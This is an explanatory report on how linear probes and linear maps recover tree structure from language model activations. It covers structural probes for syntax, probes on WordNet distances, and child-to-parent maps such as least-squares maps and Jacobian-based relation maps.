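# Linear probes and maps for hierarchical structure in language model activations

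## What does it mean for activations to represent a hierarchy linearly?

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It learns to do this from raw text, without labelled taxonomies or parsed sentences. Once trained, it can complete "Osaka is part of" with "Japan", match a verb to a subject several words back, and trace a path through a tree described in a prompt. Each of these tasks involves a hierarchy, but the network computes only with lists of numbers. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) reported that they could recover grammatical trees from two models, ELMo and BERT. Since then, researchers have asked whether those numbers represent hierarchies in a form simple enough for a linear transformation to extract.

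### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A name such as "Babe Ruth" takes more than one token. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector in a series of processing stages called layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, which many papers call a "hidden state". Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion trained parameters, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers.

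After the last layer, the model uses the activation to predict the next token. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the model computes the inner product of the activation with each of these vectors by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of its inner product (*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, 2026). Some studies of hierarchy examine unembedding vectors, which are the same for every text, and others examine activations, which change with the context.

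Researchers must choose how to represent a concept or word with activations. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) use the activation at the last token of the lower concept's name, but average the activations over all tokens of the higher concept's name. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) averages the activations over each word's subword tokens. A result is established only for the method and layer used to obtain the vectors.

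### Trees, and where they come from

A tree consists of nodes and the edges that join them. One node, the root, has nothing above it, and every other node has exactly one parent directly above it, whose child it is. A small piece of geography will serve as an example throughout:

```
Asia
├── Eastern Asia
│   ├── Japan
│   └── China
└── Western Asia
    └── Turkey
```

A node's depth is the number of edges between it and the root, so Asia has depth 0, the two regions depth 1 and the three countries depth 2. All nodes at the same depth form a level. Tree distance is the number of edges on the path between two nodes. Japan is 1 edge from Eastern Asia, 2 from China and 4 from Turkey. Japan is also 2 edges from Asia, so distance alone does not distinguish an ancestor from a sibling.

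Sakata and colleagues place a single root above the continents, so Asia has depth 1 and Japan has depth 3 in their data. Their map "from depth 3 to depth 2" therefore goes from country to region. "Depth" can also refer to a position in the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses "layer depth" for how far along the network a layer is. From here on, this report uses "depth" only for the hierarchy and refers to network layers by number.

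Researchers have looked for three kinds of tree. One is a taxonomy, which orders concepts by "is-a" or "part-of" relations. In an example from *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), "is-a" links lead from owl to bird, then to animal and finally to organism. WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations, gives some words several parents, so Nava and Wyart had to pick one parent for each word before they could measure distances. They picked the parents that made the tree as deep as possible, and a different rule would have produced different distances. Sakata and colleagues avoid this problem by using data in which every node has a single parent, covering locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics.

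In the grammatical tree of a sentence, each node is a word and each edge connects a word to one that depends on it. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that accompanied Hewitt and Manning's paper, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". Five words separate "chef" from "was", but they are only 1 edge apart in the tree, because it was the chef who was out of food. "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but 4 edges away in the tree. Any method that recovers these tree distances must therefore pick up something other than word order.

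The remaining kind of tree exists only in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put small binary trees in a prompt, number the nodes of each tree at random and ask for the shortest path from one node to another. Because the numbering changes with each tree, a model cannot have memorised that node 5 is the root, whereas it may well have memorised that Japan is in Asia. They also study worked solutions to school mathematics problems, where each step is a node. These trees are estimates, because another language model decided which steps depend on which.

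### Matrices in small numbers

A linear transformation turns one vector into another. Each entry of the new vector is a sum of the old entries multiplied by fixed numbers, and the table of these numbers is called a matrix. For example, the matrix that sends (x, y) to (4y, 0.1x) turns (3, 2) into (8, 0.3). Researchers usually add a fixed offset vector as well and still call the transformation linear.

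The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. The matrix above has rank 2. A matrix that sends (x, y) to (4y, 0) has rank 1. It sends both (3, 2) and (7, 2) to (8, 0), so x can't be recovered from the output. Its outputs all lie on one line through the origin. Lines and planes through the origin are subspaces, as are their higher-dimensional counterparts in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

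Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into perpendicular input directions, a matching set of perpendicular output directions, and a stretching factor for each pair. The first matrix above sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) with a stretching factor of 0.1, and (0, 1) to (1, 0) with a factor of 4. Dropping the weaker pair leaves the rank-1 matrix. For a fitted matrix with millions of entries, the decomposition shows how many directions account for most of its effect, and which ones they are.

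A pseudo-inverse undoes a matrix as far as possible. The first matrix has an exact inverse, which sends (a, b) to (10b, a/4) and so maps (8, 0.3) back to (3, 2). If a little noise changes (8, 0.3) to (8, 0.8), the inverse gives (8, 2) instead, and an error of 0.5 has grown to 5. The pseudo-inverse of the rank-1 version sends (a, b) to (0, a/4), so it recovers y but not x, and gives (0, 2) with or without the noise.

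### Three things a linear fit can aim at

Suppose an activation held five numbers, one for each edge of the example tree, with a 1 for every edge that lies on the path from the root to the node.

| Node | Depth | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Eastern Asia | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Western Asia | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Japan | 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| China | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
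| Turkey | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) |

A linear fit can predict membership in a class. A linear probe is a linear function that predicts a property from an activation. Here the first coordinate is 1 for Eastern Asia and everything under it and 0 elsewhere, so a probe for Eastern Asia needs only that coordinate and a threshold of one half. The direction the probe picks out, in this case the first coordinate, is a concept vector. Such a fit doesn't use the tree, so separate probes for twenty regions could all succeed even if the vectors for Eastern and Western Asia were no closer to each other than to the vector for Western Europe.

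A more demanding aim is to recover distances and depths in the tree. In the table, the squared straight-line distance between two vectors equals the tree distance. For example, Japan and Turkey differ in four entries and lie 4 edges apart. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a matrix trained to map a model's activations to vectors arranged in this way. Depth is the sum of a vector's entries, so it can be read along a single direction. Dawes and colleagues fit such a direction for depth and a projection for distance, and call the two together H-probes. The distances between all pairs of nodes determine the tree except for the position of its root, which the depths identify.

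One can also fit a matrix that maps a child's vector to its parent's, such as the vector for Japan to the vector for Eastern Asia. Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), the method of Sakata and colleagues, fits a separate map of this kind for each level and each domain. With the toy vectors, a matrix that erases the last three numbers maps every country to its region, but it leaves Eastern Asia unchanged instead of mapping it to Asia. Another matrix erases the first two numbers and moves each country's own number into the place of its region. This matrix maps countries to regions and also maps regions to Asia. Both matrices give the same results on the three countries, so fitting to countries alone cannot distinguish them. When maps fitted at two levels differ, part of the difference may therefore come from which of several equally good matrices the fitting procedure produced.

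In a real model, any such numbers would be mixed with everything else in the activation, and the fitted matrix would have to separate them out. They also could not be exact for a large tree, because matching every distance exactly takes one dimension per edge. The location data of Sakata and colleagues have about 28,000 nodes, nearly all at the bottom level, and about as many edges, while an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions.

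### The linear representation hypothesis

The general idea behind all these fits is the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch state it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of their vectors. A familiar example is that the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The idea was not obvious for hierarchies. Lee and colleagues recount that several earlier groups thought ordinary flat space was poorly suited to trees and designed other kinds of vectors for them, some in hyperbolic space, which fits a branching structure into fewer dimensions.

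People state the linear representation hypothesis in stronger and weaker versions. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, looks false because some models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

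Lee and colleagues propose that each claim of linear representation specify one model, layer, feature and dataset. For an activation h and a feature y, the claim holds if there is a matrix W and offset b such that Wh + b predicts y with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. By this standard, "language models represent hierarchies linearly" is too vague to test, but "at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear function recovers the region of a country" can turn out false. The result can depend on the choice of feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. A poor fit to a taxonomy may likewise mean that the model organizes the same things by a different scheme.

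### Decodable is not the same as used

A good fit shows that a probe can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that this is because researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and that training doesn't involve the model's own output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes the availability of information from its causal use. For example, if an activation identifies Japan, a probe may be able to recover anything that follows from that, including membership in Eastern Asia, even if no later layer uses it. Belinkov also reports experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe could recover a property from a model whose training task didn't require that property.

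To find out whether a model uses a linear representation of a hierarchy, researchers have to change the model's activations and observe the effect. In steering, they add a vector to the activations and check whether the output changes to match. For example, while the model reads "Paris is part of", they might add a vector for "part of Germany" minus one for "part of France". In ablation, they remove the part of each activation that lies in a chosen subspace and see what the model can no longer do.

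Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness, not hierarchy, in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations into thousands of component directions. Some components with a large weight in the probe also strongly influenced the model's choice between "True" and "False", and removing these changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe changed about 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. The gap was narrower over five repeats with different samples, at 10.5 percent against 5.9, and the evidence comes from one probe in one model under instructions to deceive. The probe's direction as a whole did affect this model's behaviour, so even a successful intervention along a fitted direction doesn't show which parts of that direction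 produced the effect.

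## How does a linear probe recover distance and depth in a tree?

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a matrix, B, that maps the activations for a sentence's words to points whose squared distances match the words' tree distances as closely as possible. The new space may have fewer dimensions than the activations, and the same B is used for every sentence.

### Fitting the projection

Suppose the activations of words i and j are hᵢ and hⱼ. To get their squared distance, one subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the result by B, squares each entry and adds up the squares. Training then minimises this loss, where n is the number of words in the sentence and d(i, j) is the true tree distance:

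```
sum over sentences of  (1/n²) · sum over word pairs of  | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |
```

In the sentence about the chef who ran to the store, "store" and "was" are 4 edges apart. If a trial version of B gives them a squared distance of 6, that pair adds 2 to the inner sum. A sentence of 40 words has about 16 times as many pairs as a sentence of 10, so dividing the inner sum by n² stops long sentences from dominating the total. Gradient descent changes the entries of B in small steps that lower the total. Hewitt and Manning took their sentences and trees from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated Wall Street Journal text.

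BERT-large, the larger of their two BERT models, has activations of 1,024 numbers, so a square B has about a million entries. They also tried matrices with fewer rows, which force the tree into fewer dimensions. In all three models they examined, the recovered trees stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. The grammatical information this probe can extract therefore takes up a small part of the activation.

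Depth needs a second matrix, since distances leave the position of the root open. For the depth probe, Hewitt and Manning fit another B so that the squared length of Bh, measured from the origin, matches the word's depth. The root should end up near the origin and deeper words farther out. (H-probes read depth along a single direction instead of from a length.)

### Why squared distance suits a tree

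Hewitt and Manning matched the number of edges with a squared distance, rather than the simpler plain distance, because squaring consistently worked better in practice. There is also a geometric reason to square it, which is that squared distance can reproduce any tree exactly. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, credit this explanation to Reif and colleagues.

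The toy vectors for Asia and its countries had this property, and the same construction works for any tree. Each edge gets its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and each node is the sum of the edge vectors on its path from the root, which puts the root at the origin. The paths from the root to two nodes, u and v, run together up to their last common node and then separate. Subtracting v from u cancels the vectors for the shared edges and leaves those for the edges on the path between u and v, with a plus sign on u's side and a minus sign on v's. These vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so by Pythagoras the squared length of their sum is the number of edges on that path, whatever the signs. If v is the root, the same calculation shows that the squared length of u is its depth.

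The table checks this for four nodes of the geography example, with one coordinate each for the edges to Eastern Asia, Japan and China.

| Node | Position | Squared distance to Asia | to Eastern Asia | to Japan | to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Eastern Asia | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| China | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

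Every entry equals the number of edges between the two nodes.

Plain distance can't do this for the same four nodes, in any number of dimensions. Japan and China would have to be 2 apart, with each of them 1 away from Eastern Asia, which is possible only if Eastern Asia is the midpoint of the line between them. By the same argument, Eastern Asia is also the midpoint between Japan and Asia. A line's midpoint and one end fix its other end, so China and Asia would have to be in the same place, although they should be 2 apart. The problem arises for any node with three neighbours, such as a verb with a subject, an object and an adverb. With squared distance, the three neighbours lie at right angles to each other as seen from the middle node, and there is room for as many neighbours as there are dimensions.

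### From distances to a tree and a score

A fitted probe predicts a distance for every pair of words, but these distances are never exact whole numbers. To turn them into a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest, adding an edge between each pair unless it would close a loop.

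Suppose a probe gave these squared distances for the four places: 0.8 between Eastern Asia and Japan, 1.1 between Eastern Asia and China, 1.2 between Japan and China, 1.3 between Eastern Asia and Asia, and more for the other pairs. The procedure adds the first two edges, skips the one between Japan and China because it would close a loop, and then adds the one to Asia, so all three edges are right. If the distance between Japan and China were 1.0, the procedure would join those two and leave out the edge between Eastern Asia and China, and only two edges would be right. The usual score, UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), is the share of true edges that appear in the recovered tree. It depends only on the order of the distances, and mostly on the order among close words.

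For that reason, Hewitt and Manning also report a rank correlation between true and predicted distances, which covers distant pairs too. For the depth probe, they report how often the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root.

| Vectors given to the probe | Correct edges (%) | Rank correlation of distances | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: join each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
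| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same after an untrained network layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

The first three rows are baselines for judging the last. Joining each word to its neighbour gets almost half the edges right, because many grammatical relations in English hold between adjacent words. An untrained layer that only mixes information between words brings the score to 59.8 percent, so BERT-large's training accounts for at most the remaining 23 points or so. The baseline for roots is also high, since word identity alone is enough to pick the root more than half the time. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, by Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), uses nonsense words to test the related worry that a probe may rely on the meanings of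 words.

### Adding the type and direction of a relation

The recovered tree has no arrows or labels. It links "cat" and "chases", but the structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues proposed that the direction of the line from one word to the other encodes the missing information. Their Polar Probe is also a single matrix, but they train it on two losses at once. The first is the structural probe's loss, and the second compares pairs of edges by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for edges that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The target cosine is 1 if both edges stand for the same relation, such as "subject of", and 0 otherwise.

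Averaging the projected edges of each relation after training gives a reference direction for that relation. A new edge gets the relation whose reference direction is most nearly parallel to it. Whether the edge points the same way as the reference or the opposite way determines which of its two words is the head (the word that the other depends on).

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested this on the 16th layer of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, using 10,000 held-out relations. They measured how often two edges with the same relation are closer in angle than two edges with different relations, where 50 percent is chance. The Polar Probe reached 95 percent and the structural probe 74. The untouched activations reached 80, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to parts of speech already forming clusters. A Polar Probe fitted to a model with random weights stayed at 50, so the method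 doesn't create the directions by itself. In whole sentences, the share of edges with the right words, direction and label was 70.2 percent for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. The undirected score matched the structural probe's, and the projection again worked best with 128 dimensions.

The two losses can't both reach zero. The proof for squared distance requires every edge in a sentence to be perpendicular to every other, while the Polar Probe is trained to make all edges with the same relation parallel. In "big red car", both adjectives depend on "car" through the same relation. If both edges had length 1 and the same direction, "big" and "red" would be at the same point, although they are 2 edges apart in the tree. Judging by the scores, a compromise between the two losses works fairly well in three models on English sentences, but the models may not arrange words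 in exactly this way.

### What non-linear versions gained

Other researchers kept the aim of the structural probe but changed the transformation. Some required it to be orthogonal, for example, and White and colleagues made it nonlinear. They still multiply the activations by a matrix B, but then convert the squared distance D between the results into 2 − 2·exp(−D/(2σ²)), where σ is a constant. This value grows with D at first and then levels off at 2. The probe has as many parameters as the linear one, so a better score can't be due to extra parameters.

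White and colleagues fitted the linear and non-linear probes to multilingual BERT in six languages, with up to 12,000 sentences for each. The non-linear probe recovered more edges in all six. The gain was 2.6 percentage points in Basque, 4.8 in English and 8.4 in Tamil, where the linear probe recovered only 48.5 percent. But the non-linear probe had the best rank correlation of distances among all the probes they tried only in Basque and Turkish. They attribute this to the ceiling at 2, which makes the probe less sensitive to differences among distant words.

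White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly, but that inference looks too strong. The new quantity always increases with D, so both put the word pairs in the same order, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. For any given B, the linear and non-linear probes therefore produce the same tree, and the B found with the non-linear loss would score just as well in an ordinary linear probe. The improvement comes from a better choice of B, presumably because the new loss gives more weight to nearby words (they also added penalties that keep B simple). The result suggests that Hewitt and Manning's loss doesn't find the best linear projection for recovering edges.

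### Where in the network the tree appears

Probes fitted to separate layers score highest in the middle of the network, but these scores don't show which part of a sentence's tree becomes available first. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) divided each tree into small structures, such as the words inside the subject or the object, and a large structure, which joins the main verb to the words directly below it. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the link between "positive" and "reviews" belongs to a small structure, while the large one includes the link between "received" and "reviews".

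For each layer, they fitted a probe to a weighted average of all activations up to that layer and recorded how many edges of each structure it recovered. They then computed an "expected layer", the average layer number weighted by how much the score improved at each layer. If a score rises from 40 to 60 percent at layer 1, to 80 percent at layer 2 and no further, the expected layer is 1.5. They used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees produced by an automatic parser.

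In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the small structures had lower expected layers than the large one in every type of sentence. A probe can thus recover the structure inside the subject at earlier layers than the subject's link to the verb. In GPT-2, small and large structures appeared at about the same layers. BERT computes each word's activation from the whole sentence, whereas GPT-2, like most current language models, uses only that word and the ones before it. The order found in BERT may therefore not hold in the models people now use.

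Someya and colleagues also tested whether the timing affects the model's output. They compared the probabilities BERT assigned to sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and to the same sentences with the wrong verb form, here "avoids". The large structure tended to appear too early when BERT-base gave the wrong form a higher probability, and too late when BERT-large did. Someya and colleagues infer that there is a best time in between. However, this inference rests on 16 errors in 1,000 cases for BERT-base and 17 for BERT-large, and the evidence for "too early" and "too late" comes from different models.

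### Sentences and relations that defeat the probe

Averaging over thousands of newspaper or web sentences can hide systematic failures, because most edges in such text are short. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained the structural probe and the Polar Probe on ordinary web text, again at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large. They then tested the probes on 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

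The number of words between subject and verb affected the probes' accuracy most. When adverbs separated the two, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb edge by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also depended on depth in the tree, and for edges at depth 10 in the web text, the trained probes did no better than the raw activations. How well the model could predict each word made little difference.

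A single intervening noun can also mislead the probe. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the verb belongs to "keys" but stands next to "cabinet". For sentences like this, the Polar Probe produced more wrong trees than right ones, often joining the verb to both nouns. It did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so that the verb form fitted either. In sentences with clauses inside clauses, word distance outweighs depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the pair "fox protects" is the deepest, yet the probes recovered such inner pairs more often than the outer ones, because the words in the inner pairs are close together.

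Diego-Simón and colleagues leave open whether these failures come from the probe or the model. Most edges in the training text join adjacent words, which by itself would push B towards treating words that are close in the sentence as close in the tree. The model might also store the information in a form that no linear projection can extract, or it might not represent the structure correctly. In natural sentences, the probes still did far better than a guess based on word order alone.

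Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, fitted 64-dimensional structural probes to five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and computed the share of edges recovered for each of 42 grammatical relations in the Penn Treebank. The probes did best on relations with a small, fixed set of words, such as the link between a passive auxiliary and its verb, and worst on relations between clauses, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The development data contain about as many edges of this last kind (293) as passive auxiliaries (286), so rarity doesn't explain the difference.

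The distance in words between head and dependent and the variety of the heads account for most of the differences in score between relations. Variety is measured with a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. Two equally common heads give an entropy of 1 bit if their meanings are unrelated, about 0.4 if their similarity is 0.5, and 0 if they are completely alike. A regression on these two properties and the spread of distances explains 74 percent of the variation between relations in BERT-base. In this regression, doubling every distance in a relation lowers the expected score by about 17 percentage points, and one more bit of variety among the heads lowers it by about 8. Variety among the dependents had no comparable effect.

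Vigneaux and colleagues found similar patterns in all five models, and read the effect of varied heads as a sign that the models represent grammatical relations less abstractly than linguists do. On this view, a model with a fully general notion of "object of" would place the object of any verb equally well. A model trained on sentences with shuffled words supports part of this reading. In that model, the probe did worse on some of the relations it otherwise recovers best, so ordinary models may learn those relations as fixed sequences of words. But distance doesn't make every relation harder to recover. In "I think he needs cookies", the verb "needs" depends on "think", and at least a tenth of such edges span 17 words or more. The probe recovered the long ones about as often as the short ones.

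Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point in a network, so they can't say how much their figures for rare relations would vary between runs. Model size seems to matter less than one might expect, since BERT-base, with 12 layers, scored 3 percentage points higher than GPT-J overall. BERT's access to the whole sentence is a likely reason, as BERT also scored highest with the Polar Probe.

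### Distances between concepts in WordNet

The structural probe is not limited to grammar. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the nouns of WordNet. The target distance between two nouns is the number of WordNet links on the path between them. The study uses only nouns because a probe could otherwise score well just by separating nouns from verbs. The data cover 35,352 WordNet entries, and the score is the rank correlation between true and predicted distances for entries outside the training set.

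WordNet is a harder test than a single sentence. A 30-word sentence has 29 edges, so a projection to 64 dimensions has enough dimensions to fit its tree exactly. Orhan and colleagues project to 200 dimensions, far too few to do the same for WordNet's tens of thousands of edges. Some WordNet entries also have several parents, so the target isn't strictly a tree. The best layer of Llama-2-13B reached a correlation of 0.41, and the best layer of the smaller Pythia-1.4B reached 0.29. A two-dimensional probe on Pythia still placed the larger groups of mammals sensibly in relation to each other, but it did not recover the smaller groups or the individual links. The linear fit therefore recovers a coarse outline of the taxonomy and only some of its detail.

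Some of the correlation may not reflect meaning. "Dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and also share a word. Orhan and colleagues could measure this effect in models trained on audio, which scored about 0.1 on the spoken nouns. Models trained on music, environmental sounds or French scored in the same range as those trained on English speech, so most of that 0.1 must come from similar sounds. Written names overlap in the same way. In the text models, the score rises from the first layers to the middle ones and falls towards the end. This pattern is evidence against shared words as the only explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.29 or 0.41 they contribute.

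Orhan and colleagues also fitted the probe to a Pythia text model and an audio model at successive points in training. The audio model's score rose sooner and then levelled off, while the text model's rose later and went much higher. They report that the three kinds of structure they studied appear in a fixed order: distances between speech sounds, then between nouns, then in grammatical trees. Children also learn sounds before grammar, but the networks needed 100 to 10,000 times as much language to learn them.

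## How is a linear map from child to parent fitted?

A child-to-parent map turns a child's vector into its parent's, whereas a structural probe measures distances. The simplest such map adds the same offset to every child's vector, like the offset from "king" to "queen".

### Least squares on word vectors

In *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014) examined such offsets for Chinese words. They used vectors from Skip-gram, a small network that learns one vector per word by predicting the words around it. The offset from "goldfish" to "fish" was close to the one from "prawn" to "shrimp", and the offset from "carpenter" to "labourer" was close to the one from "clown" to "actor". But the offsets for animals were far from those for occupations, so no single offset could fit both groups.

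A fixed offset also fails within one family. Adding the same vector to "Japan" and "China" leaves them as far apart as before, although both should arrive at "Eastern Asia". A matrix can shrink the differences between siblings while keeping those between families. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for the matrix Φ that minimises

```
(1/N) · sum over word pairs of  ‖Φx − y‖²
```

where x is the vector for a word, y the vector for a broader term, and N the number of pairs. This is ordinary linear regression, except that it predicts a whole vector instead of one number.

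Fu and colleagues trained on 15,247 pairs from a Chinese thesaurus. One matrix was still too simple to fit all the pairs, so they sorted them into clusters with similar offsets and fitted a separate matrix to each cluster. A matrix also gives only one output for each input, but the thesaurus places some words under several broader terms, such as "dragonfly" under both "insect" and "animal". They therefore separated direct pairs (dragonfly and insect) from indirect ones (dragonfly and animal) before clustering. Twenty clusters of direct pairs and five of indirect pairs worked best on their development data.

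To test whether y is a broader term for x, they pick the cluster whose average offset is nearest to y − x, apply its matrix to x, and check whether the result is close enough to y. They also accept a link if two accepted links connect the words through a third word. On hierarchies labelled by hand, this procedure found 68 percent of the true links, and 81 percent of the links it proposed were correct. An earlier method from the same group, which searched the web for terms that occur together, found 48 percent of the true links. Because the choice of matrix depends on y, the procedure can check a proposed parent but can't produce one from the child alone.

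Nava and Wyart point out that linear maps of this kind exist both in Skip-gram vectors and in the activations of large language models. But regression is hard to apply to large models. A matrix for the activations of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, while the location data of Sakata and colleagues contain only 22 regions for fitting the map from region to continent. Infinitely many matrices would fit those 22 examples perfectly. Regression also uses only the two sets of vectors, so the matrix it produces need not resemble anything the model computes.

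### The slope of the model's own computation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, derive the matrix from the model itself. They study facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" at some middle layer, and o the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". If the rest of the prompt stays the same, the layers in between compute o from s. This computation, F, is not linear, but near any particular activation s₀ a linear function approximates it:

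```
F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b,   where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀
```

W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, a matrix in which each entry is the rate at which one component of o changes with one component of s.

Suppose F(s) = s², where s is a single number. At s = 3, F has value 9 and slope 6, so its tangent line is 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 this line gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. Regression on the single pair (3, 9) couldn't determine a line, because infinitely many lines pass through that point. Knowing the slope as well determines the line. In the same way, the derivative of F at one example of a relation is enough to determine a full matrix W.

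A slope computed at one example may fit the others poorly, as it does at s = 5. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compute W and b at eight examples of a relation and average them. The averages are accurate if F's deviations from a linear function cancel out, in both value and slope. The prompt for each example first states the other seven facts, which makes the model more likely to answer with the right kind of object.

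W underestimates how strongly o responds to s. For the relation between an object and its superclass, o changed about three times as much from one subject to another as W predicted. Hernandez and colleagues connect this to layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size, so that F doesn't pass on changes in scale. They correct for it by multiplying W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

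The main test is whether Ws + b leads to the same next token as the full model for subjects outside the eight examples. Across 47 relations in GPT-J, the two agreed on average 43 percent of the time without the constant and 59 percent with it. In 48 percent of the relations, the map matched the model for most subjects. Several of the relations are hierarchical, such as the country of a city and the continent of a landmark. No linear method got above 6 percent for the chief executives of companies, even though GPT-J could name 69 of them correctly. The map failed most clearly on relations whose objects are people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for a linear encoding at one layer. If so, taxonomies should be easier, because each level has fewer parents than children.

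Regression on the same eight examples agreed with the model less often than the averaged Jacobian in every category of relation. The Jacobian is therefore better when examples are scarce, but regression might do as well with thousands of pairs. A fixed offset also did worse than the Jacobian, which confirms what Fu and colleagues found for word vectors. A map applied to the subject's vector before the first layers had processed it did worse too, so the map must depend on information that those layers add to the name.

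Hernandez and colleagues emphasise that their method involves no training, whereas a trained probe may learn to solve a task by itself. They do tune it, though, choosing the constant once per model and the layer of s that gives the best results for each relation. The layer can matter a lot. For the sport that an athlete plays, agreement was high from layer 7 to layer 17 and then dropped sharply. The drop disappeared when the prompt listed athletes and sports without the words "plays the sport of", so that the object came directly after the subject. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the drop to late layers replacing information about the current word with information about the next one.

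### Concept vectors from the inverted map

If W maps subjects to objects, its inverse should give the change to a subject's activation that makes the model predict a different object. To make GPT-J continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues add W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the activation for Miles Davis, where o leads to "trumpet" and o′ to "guitar". In practice they use a low-rank pseudo-inverse, which keeps only the strongest directions of W. On average across relations, 81 percent of these edits made the new object the model's top prediction.

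In their map, o is only the activation that predicts the object's first token, so the map can't distinguish "Eastern Asia" from "Eastern Europe". Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, remove this restriction by using the map only to find directions among the subjects' activations. The map's output then doesn't have to produce the right next token, so they can define o as the average activation over all tokens of the object's name and take it from an earlier layer. In Llama-2-7B, they take o from layer 21 and the subject's activation from layer 17. They exclude facts that the model gets wrong, since the activations may not contain them.

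They then invert the map. Writing W† for the low-rank pseudo-inverse, they compute

```
ṽ = average of W†(o − b) over the examples with this object
v = ṽ / ‖ṽ‖
```

The result, v, is a concept vector of length 1 for a relation paired with an object, such as "located in the country of France". To classify a new subject with activation a, they choose the object whose vector v has the largest inner product v · a. The scaling constant of Hernandez and colleagues has no effect on v, because multiplying W by a constant changes only the length of ṽ.

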